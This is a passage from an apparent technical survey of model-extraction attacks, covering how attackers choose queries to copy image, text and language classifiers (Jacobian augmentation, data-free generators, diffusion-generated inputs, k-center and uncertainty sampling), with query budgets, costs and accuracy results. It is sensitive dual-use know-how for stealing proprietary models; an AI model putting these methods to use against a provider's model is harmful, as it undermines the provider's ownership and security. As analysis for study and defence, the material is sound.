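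Random words can work on harder language tasks if the attacker starts with a good model of the language. According to the survey *On Protecting the Data Privacy of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024), Krishna and colleagues showed in 2020 that an attacker can reconstruct language classifiers from random word sequences and a few task-specific rules, without any real training data. Their victims were built on BERT, a public language model that developers adapt to their own tasks with some further training. The survey attributes the attack's success to this practice, known as transfer learning. An attacker can start from a public model too, and then only needs queries to learn what the further training changed. In Pal and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the substitute model had to learn the meaning of every word from the victim's answers.

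The task-specific rules matter when an input has several parts. Suppose the victim model judges whether one sentence implies another. Two independent strings of random words would almost never be related, so the model would give nearly every pair the same answer, as in the frog example. An attacker can avoid this by building the second string from the words of the first.

### Augmented inputs

An attacker with a few real examples can make more by altering them. Papernot and colleagues introduced the best-known method, Jacobian-based augmentation, in 2017. It uses the substitute model to decide how to alter each input:

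1. Send the real examples, called seeds, to the victim model and train a substitute model g on the answers.
2. For each input x with answer y, compute the gradient of the substitute's loss L, which measures how badly g predicts y. The gradient shows, for every pixel, whether making it brighter would raise or lower the loss.
3. Change every pixel by a fixed amount λ in the direction that raises the loss:

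x′ = x + λ · sign(∇ₓ L(g(x), y)).

4. Send the new inputs to the victim model, add them and their answers to the set, retrain g, and return to step 2.

If the gradient is 0.02 for one pixel and −0.5 for another, and λ is 0.1, the first pixel becomes 0.1 brighter and the second 0.1 darker. Computing the gradient requires no queries, because the attacker owns the substitute model.

The step moves x to x′, towards inputs that the substitute model would no longer label y. If the step crosses the substitute's boundary and the victim model still labels x′ as y, the substitute's boundary is too close to x, and retraining moves it outwards. If the victim's label changes, the victim's boundary lies between x and x′. In both cases the query tests the substitute near a boundary, where the efficient attacks on linear classifiers also concentrate their queries.

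The set doubles in every round because each input produces one new input. Starting from s seeds, r rounds yield s · 2^r inputs in total, half of which are added in the last round. Pal and colleagues ran the attack with 15 seeds for each of ten classes, and six doublings turned these 150 images into 9,600 queries.

The benefit of further rounds soon disappears. Kariyappa and colleagues started with 100 seeds and found that accuracy stopped improving after six rounds, when the set would have grown to 6,400 inputs. A seventh round would have cost another 6,400 queries for almost nothing. With λ = 0.1, six rounds can't move any pixel by more than 0.6 in total, so every seed ends up with a cluster of 63 altered versions of itself. If none of the seeds shows a truck from behind, no number of rounds will produce one. (Such near-duplicates are also easier for a provider to detect.)

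The resulting copies were poor except on simple images. On Fashion-MNIST the copy's accuracy was 62.65%, compared with 91.04% for the victim model. On CIFAR-10 it was 25.11%. On house numbers it was 17.16%, far below the 77.68% that Kariyappa and colleagues obtained there with pure noise.

Papernot and colleagues, however, used the copy to construct adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a model misclassify them, and then tried these on the victim model. A rough copy may be enough for that. In Pal and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, 82.61% of the adversarial examples made from a copy trained with Jacobian-based augmentation also fooled the victim, compared with 85.76% of those from a copy trained on random ImageNet photographs. On handwritten digits, the rates were further apart, at 40.28% and 49.77%.

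### Inputs from a generator trained during the attack

Data-free extraction starts without any real inputs. Truong et al. and Kariyappa et al. developed it at about the same time. Both attacks train a substitute model to copy the victim, along with a generator that turns random numbers into images. The attacker sends each image to the victim and measures how much the substitute's prediction differs from the victim's. The substitute is trained to reduce this difference, while the generator is trained to increase it. As the substitute improves on one kind of image, the generator moves on to images where the substitute still disagrees with the victim.

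Training the generator requires knowing how the disagreement changes when the image changes, and this depends partly on the victim model, whose internals the attacker cannot see. Both attacks therefore estimate the gradient with extra queries. The attacker moves the image x a tiny distance η in a random direction u and measures the disagreement L again:

gradient estimate = d · (L(x + ηu) − L(x)) / η · u,

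where u has length 1 and d is the number of values in the image. Averaging over m random directions makes the estimate more accurate. The generator has millions of parameters, but a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values. The attacker therefore estimates the gradient for the image alone and computes the rest exactly, since the generator's own workings are known.

An estimate from a single direction is very crude, because a random direction in 3,072 dimensions typically lies about 89 degrees from the true gradient or its opposite. But the formula gives the correct sign, so the generator always moves slightly towards more disagreement. To test whether the sign is what matters, Truong and colleagues reversed it at random half of the time, and the copy's accuracy then never exceeded 20%.

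### Where the millions of queries go

Suppose each round of the attack updates the generator N_G times and the substitute model N_S times, with B images per update. Each generator update requires m + 1 queries per image, and each substitute update requires one, so a round takes

B · (N_G · (m + 1) + N_S)

queries. Both attacks use one generator update and five substitute updates per round. Truong and colleagues set B = 256 and m = 1, which gives 1,792 queries per round, and 71% of them train the substitute model. Kariyappa and colleagues set B = 128 and m = 10, which gives 2,048 queries, and only 31% train the substitute model.

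Truong and colleagues used 20 million queries to copy a CIFAR-10 model, and their copy reached 88.1% accuracy, compared with 95.5% for the victim. Ten million more queries raised this to 89.9%. They needed only 2 million queries to copy a house-number classifier to 95.2% accuracy, one point below the victim. Kariyappa and colleagues used 30 million queries by default and reached 89.85% on CIFAR-10, against their victim's 92.26%. At Amazon's old price of $0.0001 per query, 20 million queries would cost $2,000, while querying with 120,000 photographs would cost $12. Sending the 20 million queries one after another, at 100 milliseconds each, would take 23 days.

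Even with exact gradients, these attacks would need millions of queries. *MEGEX* (2021) considers a service that explains its predictions by returning exact gradients, so the attacker would not need extra queries to estimate them. For the same number of rounds, the attack of Truong and colleagues would then need 6/7 as many queries, or about 17 million, and that of Kariyappa and colleagues would need 3/8 as many, or about 11 million. The remaining queries are all used to train a copy from scratch, on images that begin as noise and keep changing.

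The two groups disagree about how to divide the query budget. Truong and colleagues reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with about 10 million queries using one random direction and 20 million using ten. Kariyappa and colleagues found that one direction was best for the simpler data sets but that CIFAR-10 needed ten. When Truong and colleagues tried to reproduce Kariyappa and colleagues' attack without its code, they reached at most 45.6%, which suggests that these methods depend heavily on their settings. The reported budgets also leave out the queries used to find good settings.

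Kariyappa and colleagues also queried the house-number model with natural images, using the 50,000 photographs in the CIFAR-10 training set. The resulting copy was 92.77% accurate, compared with 94.32% when they used 30 million synthesized images. For traffic signs, the photographs did better, with 89.86% against 88.31%. The generator therefore mainly helps an attacker who has no suitable photographs. Giving the generator 100 images from the victim's domain to imitate cut the number of queries by a factor of 2 to 24, and the copies reached at least 97% of the victim's accuracy. Jacobian-based augmentation, starting from the same number of seed images, reached between 13% and 69%.

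The gradient estimates also depend on very precise answers. Both groups moved the image by a distance of 0.001, which changes a typical pixel by about 0.00002 on a scale from −1 to 1. An ordinary image file stores 256 levels per pixel, 0.008 apart, so saving the altered image would usually erase the change. A service that returns only hard labels would also defeat the estimates, because so small a step almost never changes the predicted class. In *Stealix*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the attack of Truong and colleagues with 2 million queries per class and got 23.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 11.1% on satellite images in ten classes. They attribute the low accuracy to real services rounding away small changes.

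Later attacks avoid estimating the victim's gradient. As *CaBaGe* (2024) describes it, the DisGUIDE attack trains two substitute models and rewards the generator for images on which they disagree. The attacker owns both models, so it can compute the gradient exactly without querying the victim.

| Source of queries | What the attacker starts with | Typical budget | Copy of a CIFAR-10 model | Main way it fails |
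|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural inputs | A large public collection | 10,000 to 120,000 | 85.0% agreement after 120,000 queries | The collection lacks the variety that the victim's task requires |
| Augmented inputs | 100 to 430 real examples | 6,000 to 14,000 | 25.1% accuracy after about 6,400 queries | New inputs stay close to the seeds |
| Synthesized inputs | No data | 2 to 30 million | 88.1% accuracy after 20 million queries | Rounded inputs or hard labels spoil the gradient estimates |

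### Generators that someone else has trained

Since about 2023, attackers have been able to use public generators such as Stable Diffusion, which turns a written description into a picture. These models learned what photographs look like from huge collections of captioned images, so the attacker doesn't need queries to train them.

Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *StolenLoRA*, assumed that the attacker knows the names of the victim's classes. A language model wrote descriptions of each class that varied in details such as background, angle and lighting, and an image generator turned them into images. With 10,000 queries, the copy of an indoor-scene classifier was right on 82.6% of test images, or 96.6% as often as the victim. The copy of a classifier for 102 kinds of flowers reached 93.7%, compared with 98.7% for the victim. With the same budget, the attack of Truong and colleagues stayed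 below 3% accuracy on all five data sets.

Natural photographs were a much stronger baseline. Querying with random pictures from a collection of 3 million gave 79.2% on the indoor scenes and 76.2% on the flowers. On food, it gave 82.5%, compared with 80.6% for the generated images. All these copies started from the same pretrained model as the victim. When Wang and colleagues started from a different one, the best results with generated images fell to 65.1% on the scenes and 61.2% on the flowers.

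Class names can be poor descriptions for an image generator. The word "river" produces a landscape seen from the ground, while a satellite classifier needs a view from above. Zhuang and colleagues therefore gave the attacker one real image per class and used the victim model's answers to improve the descriptions. Their method generates ten images from a description and counts how many the victim model assigns to the intended class. It then combines and alters the examples used to write the best descriptions, and uses the results to produce new descriptions. In one run, the real image for "person" also showed a large dog. The first description produced pictures of dogs, none of which the victim model classified as a person. The method used one of these pictures as an example of what to avoid, and the victim model classified every image from the improved description as a person. The descriptions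 are mostly gibberish to a human reader.

With 500 queries per class and only hard labels, the copy of the satellite model reached 65.9% accuracy. Using images generated from class names gave 51.2%, and the victim itself had 98.2%. On CIFAR-10, 5,000 queries gave 49.6%, compared with 76.7% for the same number of real training images.

High accuracy after few queries can be misleading if the attacker's model was already good before the first query. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, first trained a substitute model on generated images, labelling each with the class name in its description. This substitute classified 80.6% of test images correctly before any queries and about 81.5% after 5,000 queries to a CIFAR-10 model, a gain of about one percentage point. With 200,000 queries, it reached 87.86%.

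Thesia and Suthar (2026), in *DiMEx*, search the vectors from which Stable Diffusion builds images. They look for images that make the victim model uncertain and query small variations of each. With hard labels from a CIFAR-10 model, they report 41.5% agreement after 2,000 queries, 68.9% after 10,000 and 83.1% after 100,000. It is unclear how the search works in this setting, because a hard label doesn't show how uncertain the victim is. Their comparison with older attacks is also doubtful, because they credit the attack of Truong and colleagues with 62.3% after 10,000 queries, whereas Shi and colleagues measured 10.5% after 5,000, which is about chance level.

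Pretrained generators have thus reduced the number of queries needed by an attacker without a photograph collection from millions to thousands or tens of thousands, though copies made with a few thousand are often rough. This is about the same range as for natural photographs, since the generator in effect replaces the collection. It also has similar gaps. When Zhuang and colleagues copied a filter for sexual images, they found that simple descriptions produced no unsafe pictures, which left the copy at 50%, no better than guessing. Their own method reached 73%. They also had difficulty with medical images, about which the generator had learned little.

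When the victim is a language model, more queries don't reliably produce a better copy. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) varied the budget of four attacks from 100 to 10,000 queries. As the budget grew, one attack produced slightly more capable copies and another produced copies of about the same capability, but the copies from both resembled the victim much less at 10,000 queries. The other two attacks produced less capable copies as the budget grew, and for one of them capability fell most sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 queries.

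## How the selection rules choose the next query

Attacks on deep networks usually choose their queries in batches. Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Framework for the Extraction of Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Public Data*, use this loop:

1. Query a random seed set from the pool.
2. Train the substitute model on all the answers so far.
3. Run the substitute model on every input that remains in the pool. This takes no queries.
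4. Score these inputs with a selection rule, and query the batch that the rule picks.
5. Return to step 2, and stop after a final round of training when the budget runs out.

With a budget of 10,000 queries, the attack uses 2,000 random queries for a validation set to monitor training and 1,000 for the seed set. The other 7,000 form ten batches of 700, so the attack trains 11 networks, one on the seed set and one after each batch. Choosing inputs one at a time would require training about 7,000 networks. Sener and Savarese (2017) point out in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks* that a single extra label would also hardly change a network.

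Most of the rules for step 4 come from ordinary active learning and are still in use. For example, *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) applies several of them to choose which programs an expert should label.

### Uncertainty sampling

Uncertainty sampling queries the inputs about which the substitute model is least sure. Let p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on be its class probabilities for an input, from largest to smallest. Three scores are common:

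- Least confidence picks the inputs with the largest 1 − p₁.
- Margin picks those with the smallest p₁ − p₂.
- Entropy picks those with the largest −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ.

With two classes, all three rules give the same ranking. With more classes, entropy favors inputs that could belong to any of several classes, while margin favors inputs whose top two classes are almost equally likely. Margin suits an attacker who wants high agreement with the victim model, because agreement depends only on the top class. Entropy better suits one who wants to match the victim model's probabilities.

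Suppose the substitute model classifies images as cats, dogs or ships, and the attacker can query two of the five inputs left in the pool. A and B are consecutive frames of a video of a foggy harbor, C and D are photographs of the same fox, and E is a damaged image file.

| Input | Cat | Dog | Ship | Entropy (bits) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 1.58 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 1.58 | 0.03 |
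| C | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 1.07 | 0.01 |
| D | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.04 | 1.20 | 0.02 |
| E | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 1.11 | 0.12 |

Entropy and least confidence both pick A and B, while margin picks C and D. Either way, the attacker uses two queries but learns little more than one would reveal, because the victim model will almost certainly put both pictures in the same class. If the attacker retrained the substitute after querying B, its confidence on A would probably rise, and the rule would select a different input next. Within a batch, however, the rule scores each input without considering the others.

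Better estimates of uncertainty don't ensure that the queries cover the data. Sener and Savarese tested an idealized rule that used the true labels to favor images on which the current model had a large loss. When they plotted 1,000 of its choices, large parts of the data contained no queries.

### Core-set selection

Core-set selection spreads the queries out. It looks for a batch that leaves no input in the pool far from its nearest labelled input. If s is the set of labelled inputs including the new batch, the aim is to minimize the covering radius

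δ = max over x in the pool of ( min over z in s of ‖x − z‖ ).

Choosing the batch that minimizes the covering radius, the largest distance from any input to its nearest labelled one, is the k-center problem, which is NP-hard. The greedy method picks the input farthest from all labelled ones, treats it as labelled, and repeats until the batch is full. The resulting covering radius is at most twice the smallest possible.

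The greedy method tends to pick inputs at the edge of the pool. Suppose the pool is the points 0, 1, 2, …, 12 on a line, and only 0 has a label. The best single query is 8, which leaves every point within 4 of a labelled one. The greedy method queries 12, which leaves the point 6 at a distance of 6 from the nearest labelled point.

Sener and Savarese use a bound on the model's average loss to justify covering the pool. If the model fits all the labelled inputs perfectly, and both its loss and the label probabilities change only gradually from one input to the next, the average loss over a pool of n inputs is at most of order δ + 1/√n, where δ is the largest distance from any input in the pool to its nearest labelled input. A new label improves this bound only if it reduces δ. The bound doesn't strictly apply to an attack on a victim model that returns hard labels, because the probability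 of a class then jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary instead of changing gradually.

The choice of query also depends on how the attacker measures distance. Sener and Savarese compare the activations of the network's last fully connected layer, while Pal and colleagues compare the substitute model's probability vectors. These vectors have few entries, so two quite different images can have the same vector if the substitute splits its probability between the same classes in the same proportions.

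In the five-input example, suppose the attacker has already labelled one clear example of each class, for which the substitute gives the right class a probability of 0.90 and the others 0.05 each. The distances between probability vectors are:

| Input | Distance to the nearest labelled input | Same distance after picking B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.65 | picked |
| C | 0.60 | 0.34 |
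| D | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| E | 0.52 | 0.43 |

The greedy method queries B first. Querying A would then add almost nothing, so the method avoids querying both. But the farthest remaining input is E, the damaged file. E is far from everything else because nothing in the real data resembles it, so its label improves the substitute model very little.

Sener and Savarese reduce this waste with a slower method that is allowed to leave one in 10,000 inputs uncovered. For a pool of 100,000 photographs, that is ten images, which may be too few if the attacker collected the pool carelessly from the internet. Pal and colleagues use the greedy k-center method without this allowance. They also note that k-center ignores whether each input is informative, so it can use queries in regions where the substitute already matches the victim.

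### Distance to the boundary

A network's confidence can be a poor guide to how close an input is to the boundary between classes, because a small adversarial change to the input can overturn even a confident prediction. *Adversarial Active Learning for Deep Networks* (Ducoffe and Precioso, 2018) therefore ranks inputs by the size of the smallest change that alters the model's prediction.

They estimate this change with an algorithm called DeepFool. For two classes, let g(x) be the substitute's score, which is positive for one class and negative for the other. DeepFool treats g as a flat slope around x and moves straight to the point where that slope reaches zero:

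step = −g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖² · ∇g(x).

For g(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 and x = (3, 4), the score is 20 and the gradient is (3, 4). The step is (−2.4, −3.2), which has length 4 and ends exactly on the boundary. A network's score is curved, so DeepFool repeats the step until the prediction changes. The true distance to the boundary is at most the length of the resulting change.

This ranking can differ from the ranking by confidence. Suppose one image has a score of 2 and another a score of 4. If the score changes by 1 per unit of distance near the first image and by 8 near the second, the boundary is about 2 units from the first and half a unit from the second. A smaller change is therefore enough to flip the second prediction, even though it is more confident.

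Ducoffe and Precioso also add the altered copy of each image to the training data, with the original's label. This gives two training examples per query, though *On Improving Deep Active Learning with Formal Verification* (2025) points out that a single altered copy explores little of the boundary around an image. Reusing the label is reasonable when a person supplies it, because people hardly notice the change. It is riskier in extraction, where the change may also fool the victim model, so Pal and colleagues train only on the unaltered images. They don't use DeepFool for text because it is difficult to adapt.

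DeepFool also scores each input separately, so a batch can again contain many near-duplicates. Pal and colleagues therefore combine it with k-center. For a total budget of B queries, they first keep the B inputs closest to the substitute's boundary, then use k-center to pick a batch from these.

The five inputs show why filtering before k-center can help. If margin stands in for DeepFool's distance, keeping the best four inputs removes E. K-center then picks B and then C, so the attacker gets one frame of the harbor and one photograph of the fox. The filter has less effect when the budget is large. With 30,000 queries and a pool of 100,000, it keeps almost a third of the pool, and some outliers may get through.

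### Marich

A query is especially useful if the substitute and the victim disagree on it, but the attacker can't know this before sending it. Karmakar and Basu (2023), in *Marich*, estimate where the two models disagree from the answers they already have. After a random start, each round of their attack applies three filters:

1. *Entropy.* Keep the inputs for which the substitute's prediction has the highest entropy.
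2. *Diversity.* For each of these, compute how the entropy would change with every pixel or other feature. Sort the inputs into groups with similar gradients, one group per class, and keep those nearest to the group centers.
3. *Mismatch.* Among the inputs queried in earlier rounds, find those where the substitute fits the victim's answer worst. Of the remaining candidates, query the ones closest to these.

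For example, the filters might reduce a pool of 100,000 inputs to 2,000, then 1,000, and finally 500 queries. The first filter has to process the whole pool, so Karmakar and Basu use the one that needs the least compute. All three filters work with hard labels.

The attack comes from an objective that rewards high entropy in the substitute's predictions and penalizes their mismatch with the victim's. Querying where the mismatch seems largest is a heuristic for reducing that penalty, because training on the victim's answers should bring the two models' predictions closer there.

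A drawback of running the entropy filter first is that it discards images the substitute is confidently wrong about before they reach the mismatch filter. The mismatch filter also has little information to use if the substitute fits all its training data almost perfectly, as large networks often do. On the other hand, choosing inputs near group centers makes Marich less likely than k-center to query a damaged file.

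### Kernel machines

Smaller models train quickly enough for the attacker to choose one query at a time. Chandrasekaran and colleagues do this for kernel support vector machines, which classify an input x by the sign of

g(x) = Σ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b.

The kernel K measures how similar x is to a training input xᵢ, and training sets the weights αᵢ and the constant b. Extended adaptive training starts with a substitute trained on uniformly random queries. In each round, it draws k random inputs, uses the substitute to compute g(x) for each, queries the one with the smallest |g(x)|, and retrains. With k = 100, the chosen input is on average among the 1% of inputs with the smallest |g(x)|.

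The earlier attack by Tramèr and colleagues found points near the victim's boundary by line search, which takes several queries per point. Extended adaptive training uses one query per round, but it searches near the substitute's boundary, which may not match the victim's.

With the common radial kernel, K shrinks to zero far from the training inputs, so g(x) approaches b. If b is close to zero, the method keeps exploring these empty regions. If b is large, the method ignores them, along with any part of the victim's boundary they contain.

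### Decision trees and weighted answers

All the rules so far produce a biased sample. If most queries lie near the boundary, the substitute's error on the labelled inputs will be much higher than its error on the whole pool. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, correct this by making each query a matter of chance. The learner assigns every input a probability p, queries it with that probability, and gives the answer a weight of 1/p. After n inputs, the estimated error of a model h is

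(1/n) · Σ (1/pᵢ) · [h(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ],

where the sum covers only the queried inputs and the bracket is 1 if h is wrong and 0 otherwise.

This estimate is unbiased. An input on which h is wrong adds 1/p to the sum with probability p and nothing otherwise, so its expected contribution is

p · (1/p) + (1 − p) · 0 = 1,

the same as if the learner had queried every input. The value of p may depend on the input and on earlier answers, but it must be above zero and the learner must set it before seeing the answer.

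Suppose a tree is wrong on 30 of 900 easy inputs and 40 of 100 hard ones, so its true error is 7%. The learner queries easy inputs with probability 0.1 and hard ones with probability 1. On average it gets 190 answers, and the tree is wrong on 3 + 40 = 43 of them, or 23%. Weighting each answer by one over its query probability makes the errors count as 3 · 10 + 40 = 70 out of 1,000, or 7%.

Weighting each answer by 1/p increases the variance, since an answer with p = 0.001 counts a thousand times. Entropy, margin and k-center can't use this correction, because they give most inputs a probability of zero. An attacker who uses them needs a separate random sample to estimate the error, such as the 2,000 validation queries in Pal and colleagues' attack.

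Chandrasekaran and colleagues extract decision trees with the version of this method in *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints*. For each new input, the learner takes the current tree and builds an alternative by changing the label of the leaf that the input reaches. Let G be the amount by which this change raises the estimated error. A small G means that the answers so far barely support the leaf's label, so the learner queries the input with certainty. Otherwise it sets p to roughly

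(1/G² + 1/G) · C · (log n)/n, or to 1 if this is larger than 1,

where C is a constant that controls how cautious the learner is. With the settings from that paper's experiments, the learner always queries the 5,000th input if G is at most 0.13. If G is 0.30, it does so with a probability of 23%.

For a random forest, building the alternative means changing several trees. If 60 of 100 trees vote for a class, flipping 11 of them reverses the result. There are about 343 billion ways to choose those 11, so Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest trying random choices and keeping the one with the smallest estimated error.

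### When the substitute model is still poor

A rule guided by the substitute model can do worse than random querying in the first few rounds, which is known as the cold-start problem. With only a few labels, the substitute's uncertainty depends largely on which inputs were in the seed set. Ducoffe and Precioso found that a network trained on 100 labeled handwritten digits reached 58% accuracy with entropy sampling and 78% with random sampling, although entropy sampling was slightly ahead by 1,000 labels.

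The seed set may also miss a class. If the victim model assigns a class to 0.2% of the pool, 1,000 random queries have about a 14% chance of missing it. The substitute then has no training examples of that class and may confidently assign its members to another one. Entropy, margin and DeepFool skip confident predictions that lie far from the substitute's boundary, so they may never query these inputs. The result resembles the missed triangle in Cohn and colleagues' example. K-center can also miss them, because it measures distances with the same poor substitute.

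The weighted method for trees partly avoids this problem. With the settings above, it queries nearly all of the first 100 inputs regardless of the answers, so it begins as random querying and becomes selective only later. An attacker extracting a deep network can similarly use a larger seed set, but this leaves fewer queries for the selection rule.

Starting from a public pretrained model takes no queries. *SUGFW+* (2026) does this for medical images. It uses the uncertainty of a general segmentation model that hasn't yet trained on the images to choose which ones experts should label. In an extraction attack, the attacker could use a pretrained network to compute the distances for k-center before the first query. Those distances would reflect what the network learned from its original task, so they could miss distinctions that matter to the victim model.

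## Selection rules compared with random querying in experiments

A selection rule saves queries if random querying needs more to produce an equally good copy. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues tested this on small models that returned only hard labels, comparing three ways of picking queries. Uniform retraining sends random inputs from the whole input space. Line-search retraining uses binary search to find points close to the victim's boundary. Adaptive retraining starts with uniform inputs, then in each round queries points near the current substitute model's boundary.

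The benefit depended on the type of victim model. For linear classifiers with two classes, line searches and adaptive retraining, which both look for a boundary, beat uniform inputs, and adaptive retraining did best. It took 827 queries on average to produce a copy that matched the victim model on more than 99% of the tested inputs. At small query budgets it also beat Lowd and Meek's attack, which overtook it once there were enough queries for a line search along every feature. For linear models with more than two classes, adaptive retraining was clearly the best, but line searches did no better than uniform inputs, possibly because the attacker has to divide them among several boundaries. Adaptive retraining also did best on kernel support vector machines. For small neural networks, neither method did much better than uniform inputs. With 100 queries per parameter, or 108,200 on average,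 the copies reached 99.16% agreement on held-out data.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues later compared their method for kernel machines, extended adaptive training, with adaptive retraining:

| Data set | Adaptive retraining: queries | Accuracy | Extended adaptive training: queries | Accuracy | Ratio of queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 11,301 | 98.5% | 1,001 | 94.5% | 11 |
| Breast Cancer | 1,101 | 99.3% | 119 | 96.4% | 9 |
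| Adult | 10,901 | 97.0% | 48 | 98.2% | 227 |
| Diabetes | 901 | 98.5% | 166 | 94.8% | 5 |

(The paper gives the largest ratio as 224.) The ratios overstate the reduction in queries on three of the four data sets, because the newer method's copies made about 3.5 to 5 times as many errors. If the error of adaptive retraining falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of queries, it would have matched the newer method's accuracy on these three data sets with about 3,080, 210 and 260 queries, which is 1.6 to 3.1 times as many as the newer method used. On the fourth data set, the census records in Adult, the newer method produced a better copy with 48 queries than adaptive retraining did with 10,901.

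On decision trees, the weighted active learner needed about 13 times as many queries as path tracing for both the census records and a survey about happiness (254,892 against 18,907 for the survey), but only 1.5 times as many for a small data set of iris flowers. Path tracing had the advantage of seeing leaf identities. Neither the kernel nor the tree experiments include random querying as a baseline, so they can't be used to measure how many queries selection itself saved.

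### Six deep classifiers

Pal and colleagues included random querying in their attacks on three image classifiers and three text classifiers. The victims returned hard labels, and the budgets ranged from 10,000 to 30,000 queries. The table below shows the rule that did best with 20,000 queries. The last column gives an estimate, interpolated between the tested budgets, of how many random queries would reach the same agreement.

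| Victim's task | Best rule at 20,000 queries | Random, 20,000 | Random, 25,000 | Random, 30,000 | Random queries for the same agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97.65% (DeepFool + k-center) | 95.90% | 97.48% | 97.36% | over 30,000 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 73.47% (DeepFool + k-center) | 71.38% | 75.33% | 76.82% | 22,600 |
| Traffic signs | 84.29% (DeepFool + k-center) | 79.49% | 82.14% | 83.84% | over 30,000 |
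| Short film reviews | 81.96% (k-center) | 79.46% | 81.33% | 82.36% | 28,100 |
| Long film reviews | 81.78% (uncertainty) | 74.70% | 80.71% | 79.23% | over 30,000 |
| News topics | 84.21% (k-center) | 82.76% | 83.97% | 84.20% | 30,000 |

On five of the six victim models, the best rule saved roughly 30% or more of the queries. On CIFAR-10 it saved about 12%, and an attacker who sent 5,000 more random queries would have got a better copy. These savings are modest compared with those from binary search on a threshold. At Amazon's old price of $0.0001 per query, sending 10,000 fewer queries saves one dollar, but requires the attacker to train eleven networks instead of one. The savings are small partly because the rules choose only 70% of the queries, and the rest are random.

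The table also flatters the rules, because an attacker has to choose one before knowing which will do best. Averaged over the five budgets, each rule's lead over random querying was as follows, in percentage points:

| Victim's task | Uncertainty (entropy) | K-center | DeepFool | DeepFool + k-center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
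| Traffic signs | −0.1 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Short film reviews | 1.7 | 2.1 | not tested | not tested |
| Long film reviews | 2.5 | 3.3 | not tested | not tested |
| News topics | 1.4 | 1.0 | not tested | not tested |

Uncertainty sampling did worse than random querying in six of the 15 image comparisons and one of the 15 text comparisons. Its worst result was on traffic signs with 15,000 queries, where it was 3.8 points behind. K-center did worse than random querying in two of 30 comparisons. The combination of DeepFool and k-center had the highest agreement in eight of the 15 image comparisons, but its average lead on images was 1.8 points, the same as k-center alone. On CIFAR-10 with 10,000 queries, the combination was 2.2 points behind random querying. On text, k-center had the highest agreement nine times and uncertainty sampling six times.

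Pal and colleagues note that their weak results for uncertainty sampling agree with those of Ducoffe and Precioso. On traffic signs, uncertainty sampling did worse than random querying at the two smallest budgets but better by 0.6 to 1.7 points at the three larger ones. Whether a selection rule helps can therefore depend on how many queries the attacker makes.

Individual figures in these experiments are unreliable. The paper reports one agreement figure per setting, with no measure of spread. In ten of the 96 steps from one budget to the next, agreement falls even though the attacker sends 5,000 more queries. On the long film reviews, random querying scored 78.79% with 15,000 queries, 74.70% with 20,000 and 80.71% with 25,000. Uncertainty sampling's seven-point lead at 20,000 is therefore largely due to one bad run of the baseline. The overall advantage of k-center is much less likely to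 be due to chance. If k-center were no better than random querying and the runs were independent, it would win at least 28 of 30 comparisons about once in two million tries.

Retraining more often helped little. With 10,000 queries, selecting them in 20 rounds instead of 10 raised agreement by 0.9 points on the digits and by less than 0.1 points on the photographs and traffic signs.

Getting probabilities instead of hard labels made a much larger difference than the choice of selection rule. With 10,000 queries and probabilities, agreement on traffic signs was 86.90%, which no rule reached with 30,000 hard labels. On the digits it was 98.61%, slightly higher than with hard labels for the whole pool of 120,000 photographs. On CIFAR-10, matching 10,000 queries with probabilities took at least 25,000 well-chosen queries with hard labels. If a provider stops returning probabilities, a good selection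 rule therefore won't fully make up for this attacker's loss.

### A policy that learns which pictures to send

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Knockoff Nets*, used pools of pictures labelled by category, such as "ladder". Their adaptive attack draws a category, sends the victim model a picture from it, and makes that category more or less likely to be drawn again depending on a reward. The reward can combine the victim's confidence, the variety of its answers, and the substitute's error on the picture. Unlike uncertainty sampling, the attack can favour confident answers, because they suggest that the picture resembles the victim's training data.

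The four victim models returned probabilities. The victims and substitutes were all deep image classifiers that started from weights trained on ImageNet. The table shows the substitutes' accuracy after 60,000 queries with either random querying or the learned policy.

| Pool | Objects, 256 classes | Birds, 200 classes | Indoor scenes, 67 classes | Diabetic eye scans, 5 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
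| 2.2 million images, including the victims' training data | 76.6% → 82.7% | 68.3% → 74.7% | 68.3% → 76.3% | 48.9% → 48.3% |
| ImageNet | 75.4% → 76.2% | 68.0% → 69.7% | 66.5% → 69.9% | 47.7% → 44.6% |
| OpenImages | 73.6% → 74.2% | 65.6% → 70.1% | 69.9% → 70.2% | 47.0% → 47.7% |
| *The victim itself* | 78.8% | 76.5% | 74.9% | 58.1% |

In the first pool, the policy gained six to eight points on three of the victims. On birds, it matched 60,000 random queries with only 10,000 of its own. This pool contains the 6,000 pictures used to train the bird classifier, but 60,000 random draws would include only about 160 of them. The policy can find many more, and the categories it came to query most often corresponded to the victims' own classes.

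Most attackers won't have such a pool. In the other two pools, the policy's average gain over random querying was only 1.1 points across eight comparisons, and its largest was 4.5 points, on birds. To reach 57% accuracy on birds with OpenImages, random querying needed 1.5 times as many queries as the policy. On the eye scans, the policy did worse than random querying in two of the three pools. Orekondy and colleagues explain that this victim gave confident answers to every image, so its confidence did little to show which images were useful.

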